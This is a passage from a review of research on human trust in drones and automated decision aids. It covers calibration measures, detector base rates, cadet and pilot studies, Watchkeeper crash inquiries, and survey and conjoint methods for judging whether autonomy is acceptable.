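The dashboard and chatbot groups reported almost the same trust, with mean ratings of 4.20 and 4.23. But when the advice was wrong, people with the chatbot kept a correct answer only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard. The chatbot group agreed with 89% of the verdicts, so on average they must have accepted at least about four of the six wrong ones. Their decisions were hardly better than if they had accepted every verdict, which would have made 70% of them correct. The scores for keeping a correct answer (RSR) are rough because each person's score depends on six alerts at most. Nguyen and colleagues also tested for differences among all three groups rather than between the dashboard and the chatbot.

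Schemmer and colleagues found something similar when 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When the AI highlighted the words that led to its classification, RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, while trust ratings barely changed (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7).

These measures are harder to apply to drones at work. A rescue team doesn't look through thousands of images before running the software, and a soldier with ten seconds to approve a target can't answer both before and after seeing the software's advice. The measures also assume that people can recognise some of the machine's errors. An analyst can learn that the software mistakes rocks for people, but Schemmer and colleagues note that if its errors are random, the best policy is to follow either the person or the software, whichever is right more often. Most of the evidence also comes from beginners, who were the participants in 20 of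 the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### When to trust an alarm and when to trust silence

An operator can be right to distrust a detector's alarms but trust it when it flags nothing. Suppose a person detector flags 90% of the images that show a person and wrongly flags 2% of empty ones. If a drone brings back 5,000 images, five of which show the missing walker, the detector will flag about 4.5 of those five (5 × 0.90) and about 100 of the 4,995 empty images (4,995 × 0.02). Only 4.5 of roughly 104 alarms, or about 4%, are right.

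An operator who expects nearly every alarm to be false is therefore well calibrated. But of the about 4,896 images the detector leaves unflagged, only 0.5 on average show the walker. The chance that an unflagged image shows the walker is about 1 in 9,800, compared with 1 in 1,000 for any image before the detector ran.

A single reliability figure would hide this difference. The detector labels 98% of images correctly, but an operator who assumed that 98% of its alarms were right would overtrust them by 94 percentage points. Software that never flagged anything would label 99.9% of the images correctly and still be useless. Researchers therefore need operators to estimate separately how often the detector is right when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. The first estimate relates to compliance (acting on an alarm) and the second to reliance (taking no action when there is no alarm).

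Operators who distrust the alarms can still check them. At ten seconds per image, a person could check the 104 flagged images in about 17 minutes, while all 5,000 would take nearly 14 hours. India TV (2026) reports that software flagged dozens of spots in more than 2,600 drone photographs during a search for a missing climber in Italy in July 2025. One of the spots was his red helmet, which led rescuers to his body.

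A lack of alerts is also limited evidence that no one is there, because the detector can only find people who are visible in the images. If the walker is lying under dense trees, the detector may correctly find no one in any of the 5,000 images.

In a real search, a person detector may not be very trustworthy, either when it flags an image or when it doesn't. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, ran detectors on 18,759 images from the search for a hiker who had disappeared in Japan that April. On a standard set of test images, their better detector found 91% of the people, and 83% of its detections were right. It flagged 1,377 of the search images, and an earlier version flagged 1,522. People checked all the flagged images and passed four on to the search teams. The hiker was still missing when the paper came out.

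The detectors often mistook branches and rocks for people. They also routinely missed members of the search team, so an image with nothing flagged was weak evidence that nobody was there. Manzini and Murphy point out that people in the standard test images often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open and even hold drone controllers. Missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter.

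### How much does a good record prove?

Operators usually have a drone's record to go on rather than a laboratory test. Suppose a drone has completed 20 sorties out of 20. If its true reliability is *r*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is *r*²⁰. For a drone that fails one sortie in ten, that chance is 12%, so about one such drone in eight would have a perfect record. At a reliability of 86% the chance falls to about 5%. Twenty successes in 20 sorties therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that reliability is above about 86%. (This is a one-sided figure, meaning that it limits only how low the reliability could be.)

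The calibration error is just as uncertain. A pilot who estimates the drone's reliability at 95% after those 20 sorties could be overtrusting it by 9 points or undertrusting it by 5. It would take 59 sorties without a failure to show that reliability is above 95%, and 299 to show that it is above 99%.

Even these figures hold only if all the sorties were flown in similar conditions. If only five of the 20 were in smoke, those five successes show only that the drone's reliability in smoke is above 55%. An enemy may jam the radio link, and has most reason to do so during an attack, so a drone's record on a training range without jamming may be a poor guide to how it will perform in battle.

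Software changes can also make a record out of date. The detector that Manzini and Murphy trained in haste during the search found only 61% of the people in the standard test images, while the same design found 91% after further training. A team used to the early version would have trusted the later one far too little.

Reliability also depends on the crew. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) found that drone teams in the Japanese search had not taken their images in a way that suited automatic analysis. A manufacturer's test would not reveal that problem. There was also little experience from other searches. Murphy and Manzini list three real attempts to find people with image-analysis software, one of which succeeded, in Poland in 2021.

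Often nobody learns whether the drone was right. If it reports that a slope is empty and the missing walker is never found, the report could have been right or wrong. Okamura and Yamada did not tell their participants the correct answers, partly because real operators would rarely know them at the time. Misses are especially hard to count because people check the flagged images and seldom go back to the rest. In the example with 5,000 images, the team would discover the 100 false alarms within twenty minutes but might never learn of a miss.

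### High trust from seven participants

Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, tested an AI assistant for drone missions that help responders decide which disaster victims to treat first. The assistant uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. Seven participants monitored a simulated mission for about five minutes, once with the standard screens alone and once with the assistant's guidance. They then rated from 1 to 5 how reliable the assistant's support felt and how predictable its behaviour was. The average trust score was 4.64.

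Saha and colleagues do not report how often the assistant was right, so the trust score of 4.64 alone cannot show calibration. That score may be about right if 98% of the assistant's guidance was correct, but if only 60% was, the participants overtrusted it, which in a real disaster could leave a badly injured person waiting. The study also cannot show resolution, because the researchers did not vary the assistant's reliability to see whether trust changed with it.

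Five minutes is little time to see a machine fail. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten has a 35% chance of giving ten pieces of advice without a mistake. Participants also found the mission less mentally demanding with the assistant (1.43 out of 5, against 2.29 without it), and may have rated it highly partly for that reason. Saha and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small, but even with 700 participants they would not have known whether the trust was deserved.

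Trust and performance can diverge widely, at least in theory. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) compared several scenarios in a computer model of people working with robots. Trust was highest, at 73.2, in the scenario with unreliable robots, where teams completed only 33.4% of their tasks, the lowest rate of any scenario. The simulated people followed rules that Kalluri had written, so this is not evidence of what real operators do, but it shows how trust scores alone could mislead a researcher about which team performs best.

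Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated is unlikely to reveal the gap between perceived and actual reliability, because an operator who badly overtrusts a drone would presumably answer that the trust was justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relied on users' own judgments of whether their trust matched the system's performance, because it had no measure of that performance.

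## Do trained operators trust too much or too little?

Trained operators sometimes trust too much and sometimes too little, and the task seems to matter more than their general attitude to machines. The evidence is thin because most experiments on reliance use beginners, and studies of professional operators seldom record whether the machine was right. The most useful research is an experiment with army cadets, a simulator study of fighter pilots, and two studies of drone pilots. Inquiries into crashes of a British Army drone add detail about what can go wrong in flight.

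### Cadets and machine advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future officers are too quick to follow or to dismiss a machine's advice. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. All the cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the sample was not limited to people interested in technology. About 45% of those invited took part, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks.

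The comparison group was 702 members of the public in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They had done the same experiment in 2022 as part of a sample of 9,000. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants decided whether the aircraft in each picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback and no time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten test pictures. Five easier pictures showed enough of all three features to identify the aircraft, while five harder ones had one feature completely hidden.

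After participants answered, they received a message recommending "friendly" or "enemy" and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the message came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it described that source as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right. In some trials, participants instead read that their team could not reach them, and they got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

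Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The paper's summary statistics put the rates at 14% and 23%, while its comparison of the treatments puts them at 6.5% and 11.6%. It doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ, but the gap between the groups is similar in both. The comparison of treatments breaks down as follows:

| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
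|---|---|---|
| Advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Source described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Source described as still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group. The description of the source's testing affected only the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the source was well tested.

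Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets sensibly gave more weight to a source described as well tested, since they knew nothing else about it. But the researchers had randomly chosen whether each piece of advice was right or wrong, so it was right about half the time under either description. The cadets were therefore responding to a claimed difference in reliability that didn't exist. They had identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly on their own, so they would probably have done best by ignoring every recommendation.

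### How often did cadets follow wrong advice?

To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier pictures with AI advice, because participants could check those answers for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals include trials in which the AI was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' views and knowledge of AI, cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%) don't overlap.

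The cadets seldom gave up a right answer because the AI disagreed, but it is much less clear whether military training is the reason. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on decisions with serious consequences may be responsible, though they say they can't prove it. Their adjusted analysis included an index of participants' knowledge and experience of AI, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. So the cadets' greater knowledge of AI, at least as the survey measured it, doesn't explain the gap.

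Part of the gap may come from the dates. The public took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT and seen it make mistakes, and the cadets took part in 2025. The public were also much worse at the task, getting 52% of the practice pictures right when guessing would have got about 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores only roughly corrects for this, because each score is based on five pictures. The adjustment also left out nationality. Comparing the cadets with American civilian students tested in the same month would have been a better test of military training.

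Cadets and the public scored almost the same on the trust questionnaire, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their answers to individual questions differed much more. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were the larger group by 7 points. Cadets were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers, and these answers may have partly cancelled out in the total score.

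The experiment tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It could not show whether cadets would fail to act because a machine had raised no alarm.

### Did they reject good advice?

Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept the identification. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgement to that of a more reliable algorithm.

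The West Point experiment reported algorithm aversion rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Taken at face value, the cadets' rate would make aversion about eleven times as common among them as automation bias. The researchers conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

The numbers don't support that conclusion, because the trials counted as aversion seem to include cadets who already agreed with the AI. The paper says that it selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy pictures each, and AI advice on four ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials with advice. The reported total is 516, so the selection can have removed hardly any. The advice was right in about 258 of those trials, and the paper counts 229 of them as aversion because the cadet did not switch.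 Most of those cadets probably had no reason to switch. If they did as well in the test as in practice, their first answer was already right in about 200 of the 258 trials, and the AI had simply agreed with them.

The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. Relative AI reliance, which leaves out people who were right at first, would be a better measure. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets don't often follow wrong advice, but until someone calculates relative AI reliance from these data, it is almost no evidence of how often they refuse good advice.

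### One faulty drone among four

Operators increasingly have to judge several machines at once, and one machine's mistakes can affect their trust in the others. In a 2009 laboratory study, Keller and Rice gave people several automated aids of differing reliability. Errors by an unreliable aid also lowered trust in the reliable ones. Parnell and colleagues described this pull-down effect, which some researchers call contagion.

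Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested experienced pilots for this effect in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (described in Dolan 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, sat in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot supervised four drones of the kind the Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft. The pilot had to watch for errors, report any odd behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target. In four scenarios one of the drones made errors, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly.

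The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when there was a faulty one among them. They seem to have judged each drone on its own behaviour, which Lee and See call functional specificity. They did report a significantly higher mental workload with an unreliable drone than with reliable ones. Higher trust also went with lower workload, but this doesn't show that trust itself saved effort, because a drone that behaves well is both trusted more and needs less attention.

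The researchers also gave drones different naming schemes and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately. It had no clear effect. Lyons told Dolan that he was surprised, and that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences. The pull-down effect had also not appeared without these differences, so there was little for them to prevent.

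A null result from 13 people is weak evidence that an effect doesn't exist. Suppose the researchers had compared each pilot's average trust in the reliable drones with and without a faulty one nearby. With 13 pilots, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about 0.6 standard deviations (2.18 ÷ √13). Even if the study had found an average difference of zero, the true effect could still be a fall in trust of as much as 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized.

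If a faulty drone lowered pilots' trust in the others by half a standard deviation, a study of 13 people would find a significant effect only a little more than a third of the time. It would take about 34 pilots to find it 80% of the time. Lyons and colleagues collected several ratings from each pilot, which may have helped somewhat, but they could still easily have missed a moderate effect. Lyons stressed the small sample and said other researchers need to repeat the study. The results are better evidence against a pull-down effect large enough to make pilots abandon all four drones.

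No beginners flew the same scenarios, so the difference from the laboratory may come from the simulator rather than the pilots' experience. The simulator's four separate aircraft, each with a name and a position in the sky, are probably easier to tell apart than several aids on one screen.

The pull-down effect is sometimes justified. In the simulator, only one drone was faulty, so pilots were right to keep trusting the others. But real drones of the same type usually run the same software, so an error by one can be evidence that the others are unreliable too. Suppose a pilot thinks there is an 80% chance that the software is good and each drone makes an error on 1% of sorties, and a 20% chance that it is bad and each makes an error on 20%. Before the flight, the pilot should expect an error rate of about 5% from each drone. If one then makes an error, the chance that the software is bad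 rises to 83%, and the pilot should expect an error rate of nearly 17% from the others. If the error came from a cracked lens on that drone, the expected rate for the others should stay at about 5%. To calibrate their trust, pilots therefore need to know why a drone failed as well as which one failed.

### Why drone pilots take over

Simulator studies don't reveal much about what operators do when a real drone surprises them. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, in *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five serving in the Royal Air Force and four working for companies. The pilots averaged 527 hours on such drones. Each described one occasion when they had intervened in automated flight on their own initiative, and another when the system had acted first or signalled that it needed help.

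Of the nine interventions that the pilots started themselves, three were to avoid bad weather, one was to avoid other aircraft, and two corrected a command that the pilot had entered wrongly. In the other three, the pilots were dealing with a fault that the system had not yet reported, and they were right not to treat the lack of a fault report as proof that all was well.

When the system acted first, the usual cause was a failed sensor. Four of the nine cases involved air data sensors, which measure things such as airspeed. The pilot then has to work out whether the aircraft is in trouble or only a sensor has failed, and all the information comes through the same screens. One pilot described wondering which readings were "lying". Several said hearing the engine helped, but only someone near the drone can hear it.

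The pilots lost trust mainly when they didn't understand what the drone was doing. The researchers counted 17 remarks that linked low or falling trust to not knowing how the automation worked, and 16 that linked it to uncertainty about the drone's current state. One pilot would not have trusted the aircraft at the time "because I don't know what it's doing". Another said that automatic speed and height control can do the opposite of what the pilot asked, which makes the pilot want to take control until the reason is clear. The most common source of trust, with 14 remarks, was having seen the system work before or recover from a failure. These counts show how often a subject came up rather than how much it mattered, and two researchers who coded a sample of the remarks agreed only moderately.

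Some pilots trusted one part of the drone but took precautions in case another failed. One pilot whose aircraft was receiving bad data added airspeed because they didn't trust it to react correctly at the right moment. Doing this has little downside and leaves the automation in control, so it is a more careful response to doubt than taking over completely.

The interviews can't show whether the pilots intervened too often. Grindley and colleagues asked for events that had not ended in a crash or otherwise gone badly, which left out interventions that wrecked the drone and times when a pilot trusted the drone for too long. They also had no independent record of what would have happened if the pilot had not intervened.

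### Does experience in crewed aircraft lower trust?

Six of the nine interviewees had flown crewed aeroplanes and one had flown helicopters, so these seven may have judged drones by a different standard from the other two. Some pilots with this background said they trusted drones less than the aircraft they had flown before. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators to see whether the pattern held more widely, comparing those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft with those who had fewer.

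The two groups did not differ in propensity to trust automation, but the experienced flyers rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, the groups seem to have had similar dispositional trust but different learned trust. The flyers' years in cockpits had apparently made them trust drones less without making them suspicious of automation in general. The survey may have missed a difference in propensity, though, because even if its 38 operators were split evenly, it would reliably detect only a gap of more than about 0.9 standard deviations.

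A low trust rating may be accurate rather than a sign of undertrust. Regulators don't require most drones to be as safe as crewed aircraft, because many carry no passengers and stay away from populated areas. A former airline pilot who rates a drone below an airliner may therefore be right, and operators without that background may trust the drone too much. We would need accident and failure rates for the drones each group flew to tell which group's ratings were more accurate.

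Operators' ratings of the competence, benevolence and integrity of automation in general also predicted how trustworthy they considered drone systems.

### Overriding the Watchkeeper

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a good case for studying crew interventions that went wrong. It is a surveillance drone made by Thales, with a wingspan of nearly 11 metres and a weight of up to 500 kilograms. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains that the crew have only indirect control. They send commands from a ground station, and software moves the control surfaces to carry them out. The software also handles take-off and landing.

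On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper drone WK050 touched down too far along the runway at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, and veered to the right. Its computer did not detect that it had landed, so as the drone neared the end of the runway, it automatically abandoned the landing, powered up its engine and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was about 12 metres (40 feet) above the ground. It glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted report on the accident after a freedom of information request, and the BBC's *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quoted its main findings.

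The official report concluded that the pilot's command to cut the engine caused the accident. The automation had made one mistake, missing the touchdown, but it was already recovering safely. If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its automatic go-around, climbing and circling back for another approach.

The report establishes that the pilot overrode automation that would have saved the aircraft, but the published findings don't establish why. The pilot may have misunderstood the go-around and thought the drone was running away, which would be a misreading of the automation. The pilot may instead have recognised the go-around but doubted that the drone could complete it after such an odd landing, which would be undertrust. Or the pilot may have meant to stop the drone on the runway and acted a few seconds too late, which would be mainly a matter of timing. All three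 would look the same in a flight log.

An earlier crash, at the Boscombe Down airfield in November 2015, shows more clearly what the crew were thinking. According to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), the ground equipment for automatic landing was out of service, so the drone, WK006, was using its onboard satellite and inertial navigation. Cloud had dropped to about 30 metres (100 feet). The instructions on the crew's reference cards were to override one of the drone's checks in low cloud, because the drone would otherwise report falsely that it was close to the ground. The drone still abandoned two landings. After talking to the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew switched on a "master override", which stopped the drone from abandoning a third.

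On the third approach, the drone's laser altimeters picked up reflections from the cloud and gave a height of less than a metre. The drone dipped to get back onto its glide path, and the software registered this as a touchdown followed by a bounce. Normally, it would have abandoned the landing and gone around after a few seconds without further contact, but the override kept it in landing mode. When the drone's vertical acceleration settled, the software registered it as on the ground, although it was still about 100 metres (325 feet) up. The software then pushed the nose down to put weight on the front wheel, and the drone hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

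The crew trusted the drone too little when they discounted its automatic aborts, which would have protected it. At the same time, they trusted it too much by relying on the same software to land in cloud, which it could not safely do. Their doubts about the aborted landings were understandable, since they already knew from the reference cards that the drone gave false readings in those conditions. The inquiry listed the flawed landing logic as a cause of the crash. Another Watchkeeper had crashed in very similar circumstances in 2014, after its crew used the override to land it before a storm.

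Misleading information made it harder for operators to calibrate their trust. The manufacturer's documents described the Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, said that this was untrue and had probably led operators to expect too much of it. Thales had applied limits on landing in cloud at its own site in Wales since 2013, but had not told the Army operators at Boscombe Down. Like the West Point cadets, the crew had to base some of their trust on a description of the machine, and errors in that description could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

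Army crews also had good reasons to be wary by the time WK050 took off in 2018. At least four Watchkeepers had crashed since 2014. Janes reported that inquiries into two crashes in 2017 had found shortcomings in the flight control system. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the drone worked and for giving its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity".

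These crashes don't show how often overriding a Watchkeeper is a mistake, because inquiries investigate the flights that crash. When a pilot saves the aircraft by overriding it, the override goes in a logbook, but nobody counts those entries. To work out whether crews override too often, researchers would need a record of every override, including those that prevented an accident.

### Which errors appear in which tasks

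Trained people mostly stick to their own answer when they identify something in a picture they can check themselves. Occasionally they will switch from a right answer to a wrong one, as the cadets did less than one time in ten when the advice was wrong. A convincing explanation can make that error much more common, as it did for the people who consulted a chatbot about cyberattacks on drones. Advice on a picture the operator can't check is probably riskier still, but Kahn and colleagues left such pictures out of their count of automation bias.

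Operators who supervise drones are more likely to overtrust them by not paying attention than by agreeing with bad advice. The fighter pilots noticed faulty drones, but looking for errors was part of their task. Drone pilots told Grindley and colleagues that constant monitoring was tiring and that they could miss a wrong altitude setting while looking at something else. Busy operators may also have little choice but to use the automation, which could be why the Army aviators used the less reliable version about as much as the more reliable one. Some drone pilots said they could not fly their aircraft by hand, so they had to rely on the automation whatever they thought of it.

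Undertrust is clearest in flight control, in the few seconds after a drone does something unexpected. The interviewees felt the urge to take over before they understood what the drone was doing, and Watchkeeper crews twice switched off the protection that makes the aircraft abandon a bad landing. Operators have the least time at these moments, and often the least information, and overriding the drone is the one action always available to them.

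## How do surveys ask which level of autonomy is acceptable?

Operators may think a drone is reliable and still not want it to act without them, so how much autonomy they accept is a separate question from how much they trust it. Researchers usually study acceptance with surveys. Some surveys describe a level of autonomy and ask people to rate it, while others present short scenarios and vary the details, and the choice of design can change the answers people give.

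### Rating a described level

The most direct design describes a machine and asks people whether they would accept it. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy how willing they would be to deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission. The cadets gave a rating for each of four robots:

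- one that needs a human operator to control every function
- one that can perform some preprogrammed functions by itself
- one that can make preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas
- one that fits common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon

This design shows what share of cadets would serve alongside each robot, but not why. The robot that makes decisions about force is more independent than the one with a few preprogrammed functions, and its description also mentions shooting. A cadet who accepts only the robot with preprogrammed functions may object to machines making decisions or to machines using force.

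Twenty-seven cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy even with the robot under full human control, and 49 with the robot that had some preprogrammed functions. Galliott and Wyatt point out that these descriptions fit equipment already in Australian service, such as remotely operated gun turrets, and doubt that cadets would refuse to serve with it. They attribute the reluctance to how the questions described the machines. That is plausible, but 27 cadets are only about 3% of the sample, and some may have ticked the wrong box. A proper test would describe the same turret as a "robot" to half the cadets and by its ordinary name to the other half.

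Adding facts to a survey question can change the answers a great deal. In Michael Horowitz's 2016 study of Americans, cited by Galliott and Wyatt, 48% opposed autonomous weapons at first. Opposition fell to 27% when respondents were told that the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

### Which autonomy, and which question?

If 60% of soldiers in a survey accept "autonomous drones", nobody can tell whether they mean drones that navigate, search or fire by themselves. A better question would name the function and the person's role, for example: "The drone plots its own search path. An operator watches and can call it back at any time. How acceptable is this?"

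Surveys also ask about support, confidence, trust and willingness to use as if they were the same. A soldier may support the army's decision to buy an armed drone but have little confidence that it works in heavy rain. He may not trust it to fire near his own section but still be willing to use it because he has no alternative. Some air controllers themselves distinguish between confidence and trust.

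Researchers often ask about reasons too. Galliott and Wyatt asked the cadets to rate the importance of 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks of autonomous systems. In a related paper on design, they asked about features such as a way to see how confident a robot is in its decisions.

Importance ratings are easy to collect but don't force anyone to choose between concerns. More than 86% of the cadets called the accuracy of targeting important and 83% said the same of safety, but these ratings don't show which one they would give up for the other. A strict ranking would force that choice, but it wouldn't show how far apart the two were. Neither method shows whether a concern changes what a person will accept. It also matters who is asked each question. Galliott and Wyatt criticise two international surveys for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots because they asked only opponents of autonomous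 weapons for their reasons.

### Two surveys of pilots

Researchers can try to isolate the effect of autonomy by writing scenarios that differ only in who or what controls the aircraft. Two surveys of pilots of crewed aircraft show how much the answers depend on the details of the scenarios. These pilots were not drone operators and were judging aircraft that someone else would send up near them, so their answers don't show what operators accept.

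Lakshmi Vempati, Sabrina Woods and Scott Winter published a survey of 380 US pilots in 2022. According to Ryan (2026), in *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, they asked how willing the pilots were to fly in the same airspace as highly automated air taxis. The level of automation significantly affected their willingness, and professional pilots were more willing to fly near an air taxi with a pilot aboard than near one monitored remotely.

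In *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace*, Ozyurek (2026) asked 52 student pilots in Michigan to imagine flying a rented Cessna in clear weather, with civilian drones operating separately from crewed aircraft. Remote pilots controlled the drones in one scenario, and the drones were autonomous in the other. Autonomy had no significant effect on the students' willingness to fly (p = 0.33).

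| | 2022 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 380 | 52 |
| Other aircraft | Air taxis carrying passengers | Medium and large civilian drones |
| Comparison | Pilot aboard or remote monitoring | Remote pilot or autonomous |
| Airspace | Shared with crewed aircraft | Separate from crewed aircraft |
| Effect on willingness | Significant | Not significant |

Both results would make sense if pilots wanted a human aboard any aircraft near them but didn't mind whether software or someone on the ground controlled an empty one.

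Some pilots may prefer software to a remote pilot. Ozyurek notes that in written comments for the 2022 survey, pilots were open to greater autonomy, largely because they doubted that remote pilots had the right qualifications and experience. In an earlier survey, *Pilot's Willingness to Operate in Unmanned Aircraft System Integrated Airspace* (Vempati, 2020), pilots who had read about fully autonomous drones in separate airspace made the most positive comments. Researchers therefore can't assume that acceptance falls with each step up in autonomy.

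The 2026 survey could easily have missed a real effect. Ozyurek calls it substantially underpowered for comparing pilots with different licences and ratings, and says its null results are inconclusive. The comparison of remote and autonomous drones was probably underpowered too, even though every pilot rated both. Standard software for this analysis gives each group of pilots equal weight by default. If Ozyurek used that setting, the one pilot in the smallest group counted as much as the 25 private pilots in the largest, and the result was only about as precise as one from 14 people. A study of 14 people would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time.

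Every pilot also read the remote-pilot scenario first, which could have hidden an effect of autonomy. For example, if getting used to the idea of drones nearby raised willingness in the second scenario by 0.3 points and autonomy lowered it by 0.3 points, the survey would find no difference. If half the pilots had read the autonomous scenario first, getting used to drones would have raised both averages equally.

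Ozyurek chose separate airspace because the pilots in Vempati's study had been most positive about it, and argues that subtle differences should be easiest to detect there. Separate airspace seems more likely to hide those differences, since a pilot who will never meet the drones has little reason to care who controls them. Ozyurek acknowledges that some pilots may have thought the two scenarios equally risky.

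The questionnaire combined willingness and feelings in one score. It averaged responses to seven statements, including that the pilot would feel safe, be willing to fly, have no fear and be happy to fly. A pilot who was willing but frightened would therefore get a middling score.

Surveys can also avoid order effects by showing each person only one scenario. In *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, each of 200 people read about an air taxi whose pilot was at one of five distances, the nearest being on board. But with about 40 people per group, a study can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it is larger than about 0.6 standard deviations.

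### How a conjoint experiment works

If a scenario doesn't mention a drone's reliability, people have to guess it. A firefighter who reads that nobody supervises a drone may assume that it misses more casualties and rate it low for that reason. Researchers can avoid this with a conjoint experiment, in which they state several features of the drone and vary them all at random. Marketing researchers have used conjoint methods since the 1970s, and *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) showed how to use them to measure the effect of each feature.

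Suppose researchers want to know how much autonomy a fire brigade would accept in a search drone. They pick three features and give each two possible values:

- **Autonomy:** an operator supervises the drone, or nobody does.
- **Detection:** the drone finds 90% or 60% of the people it flies over.
- **Task:** the drone only searches, or it also drops a medical kit to anyone it finds.

Survey software builds each scenario by choosing one value of each feature at random, as if it were tossing three coins. A firefighter might first read about an unsupervised drone that detects 90% of people and only searches. She rates it from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and then rates several more random combinations. There are eight possible drones, and in this invented result their average ratings are as follows:

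| Detection and task | Supervised | Unsupervised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, search only | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 60%, search only | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 90%, search and drop kits | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| 60%, search and drop kits | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | −2 |

A marginal mean is the average rating of all scenarios with a particular feature. Here it is 7 for supervised drones and 5 for unsupervised ones. The average marginal component effect is the average change in the rating when one feature changes and the others stay the same, so removing supervision has an effect of −2.

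The comparison is fair because the software chooses the level of autonomy at random, independently of the other features, so supervised and unsupervised drones have the same mix of detection rates and tasks, apart from chance. If researchers wrote the scenarios by hand, they might make the unsupervised drone a newer model with a better detector. They could then compare an unsupervised drone that detects 90% of people (rated 8) with a supervised one that detects 60% (rated 6), and conclude that firefighters prefer drones without supervision, even though the better detector could explain the higher rating.

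The design also measures different concerns on the same scale. Lowering detection from 90% to 60% reduces the average rating by 3 points, from 7.5 to 4.5, so these firefighters care more about that drop than about supervision. This comparison applies only to the values in the survey. If the researchers had compared 90% with 85%, supervision would probably have mattered more than detection.

Real experiments usually have more features. Hainmueller and colleagues described imaginary presidential candidates by eight features, which made 186,624 possible candidates. Their 311 respondents judged 12 candidates each, for a total of 3,732, or at most 2% of the possible combinations. That was enough because each age or religion still appeared about 600 times. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports marginal means for US officers' trust in military AI of 0.68 under shared control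 and 0.59 under full autonomy, and an effect of −0.09 for full autonomy compared with shared control.

### Acceptable or just preferable?

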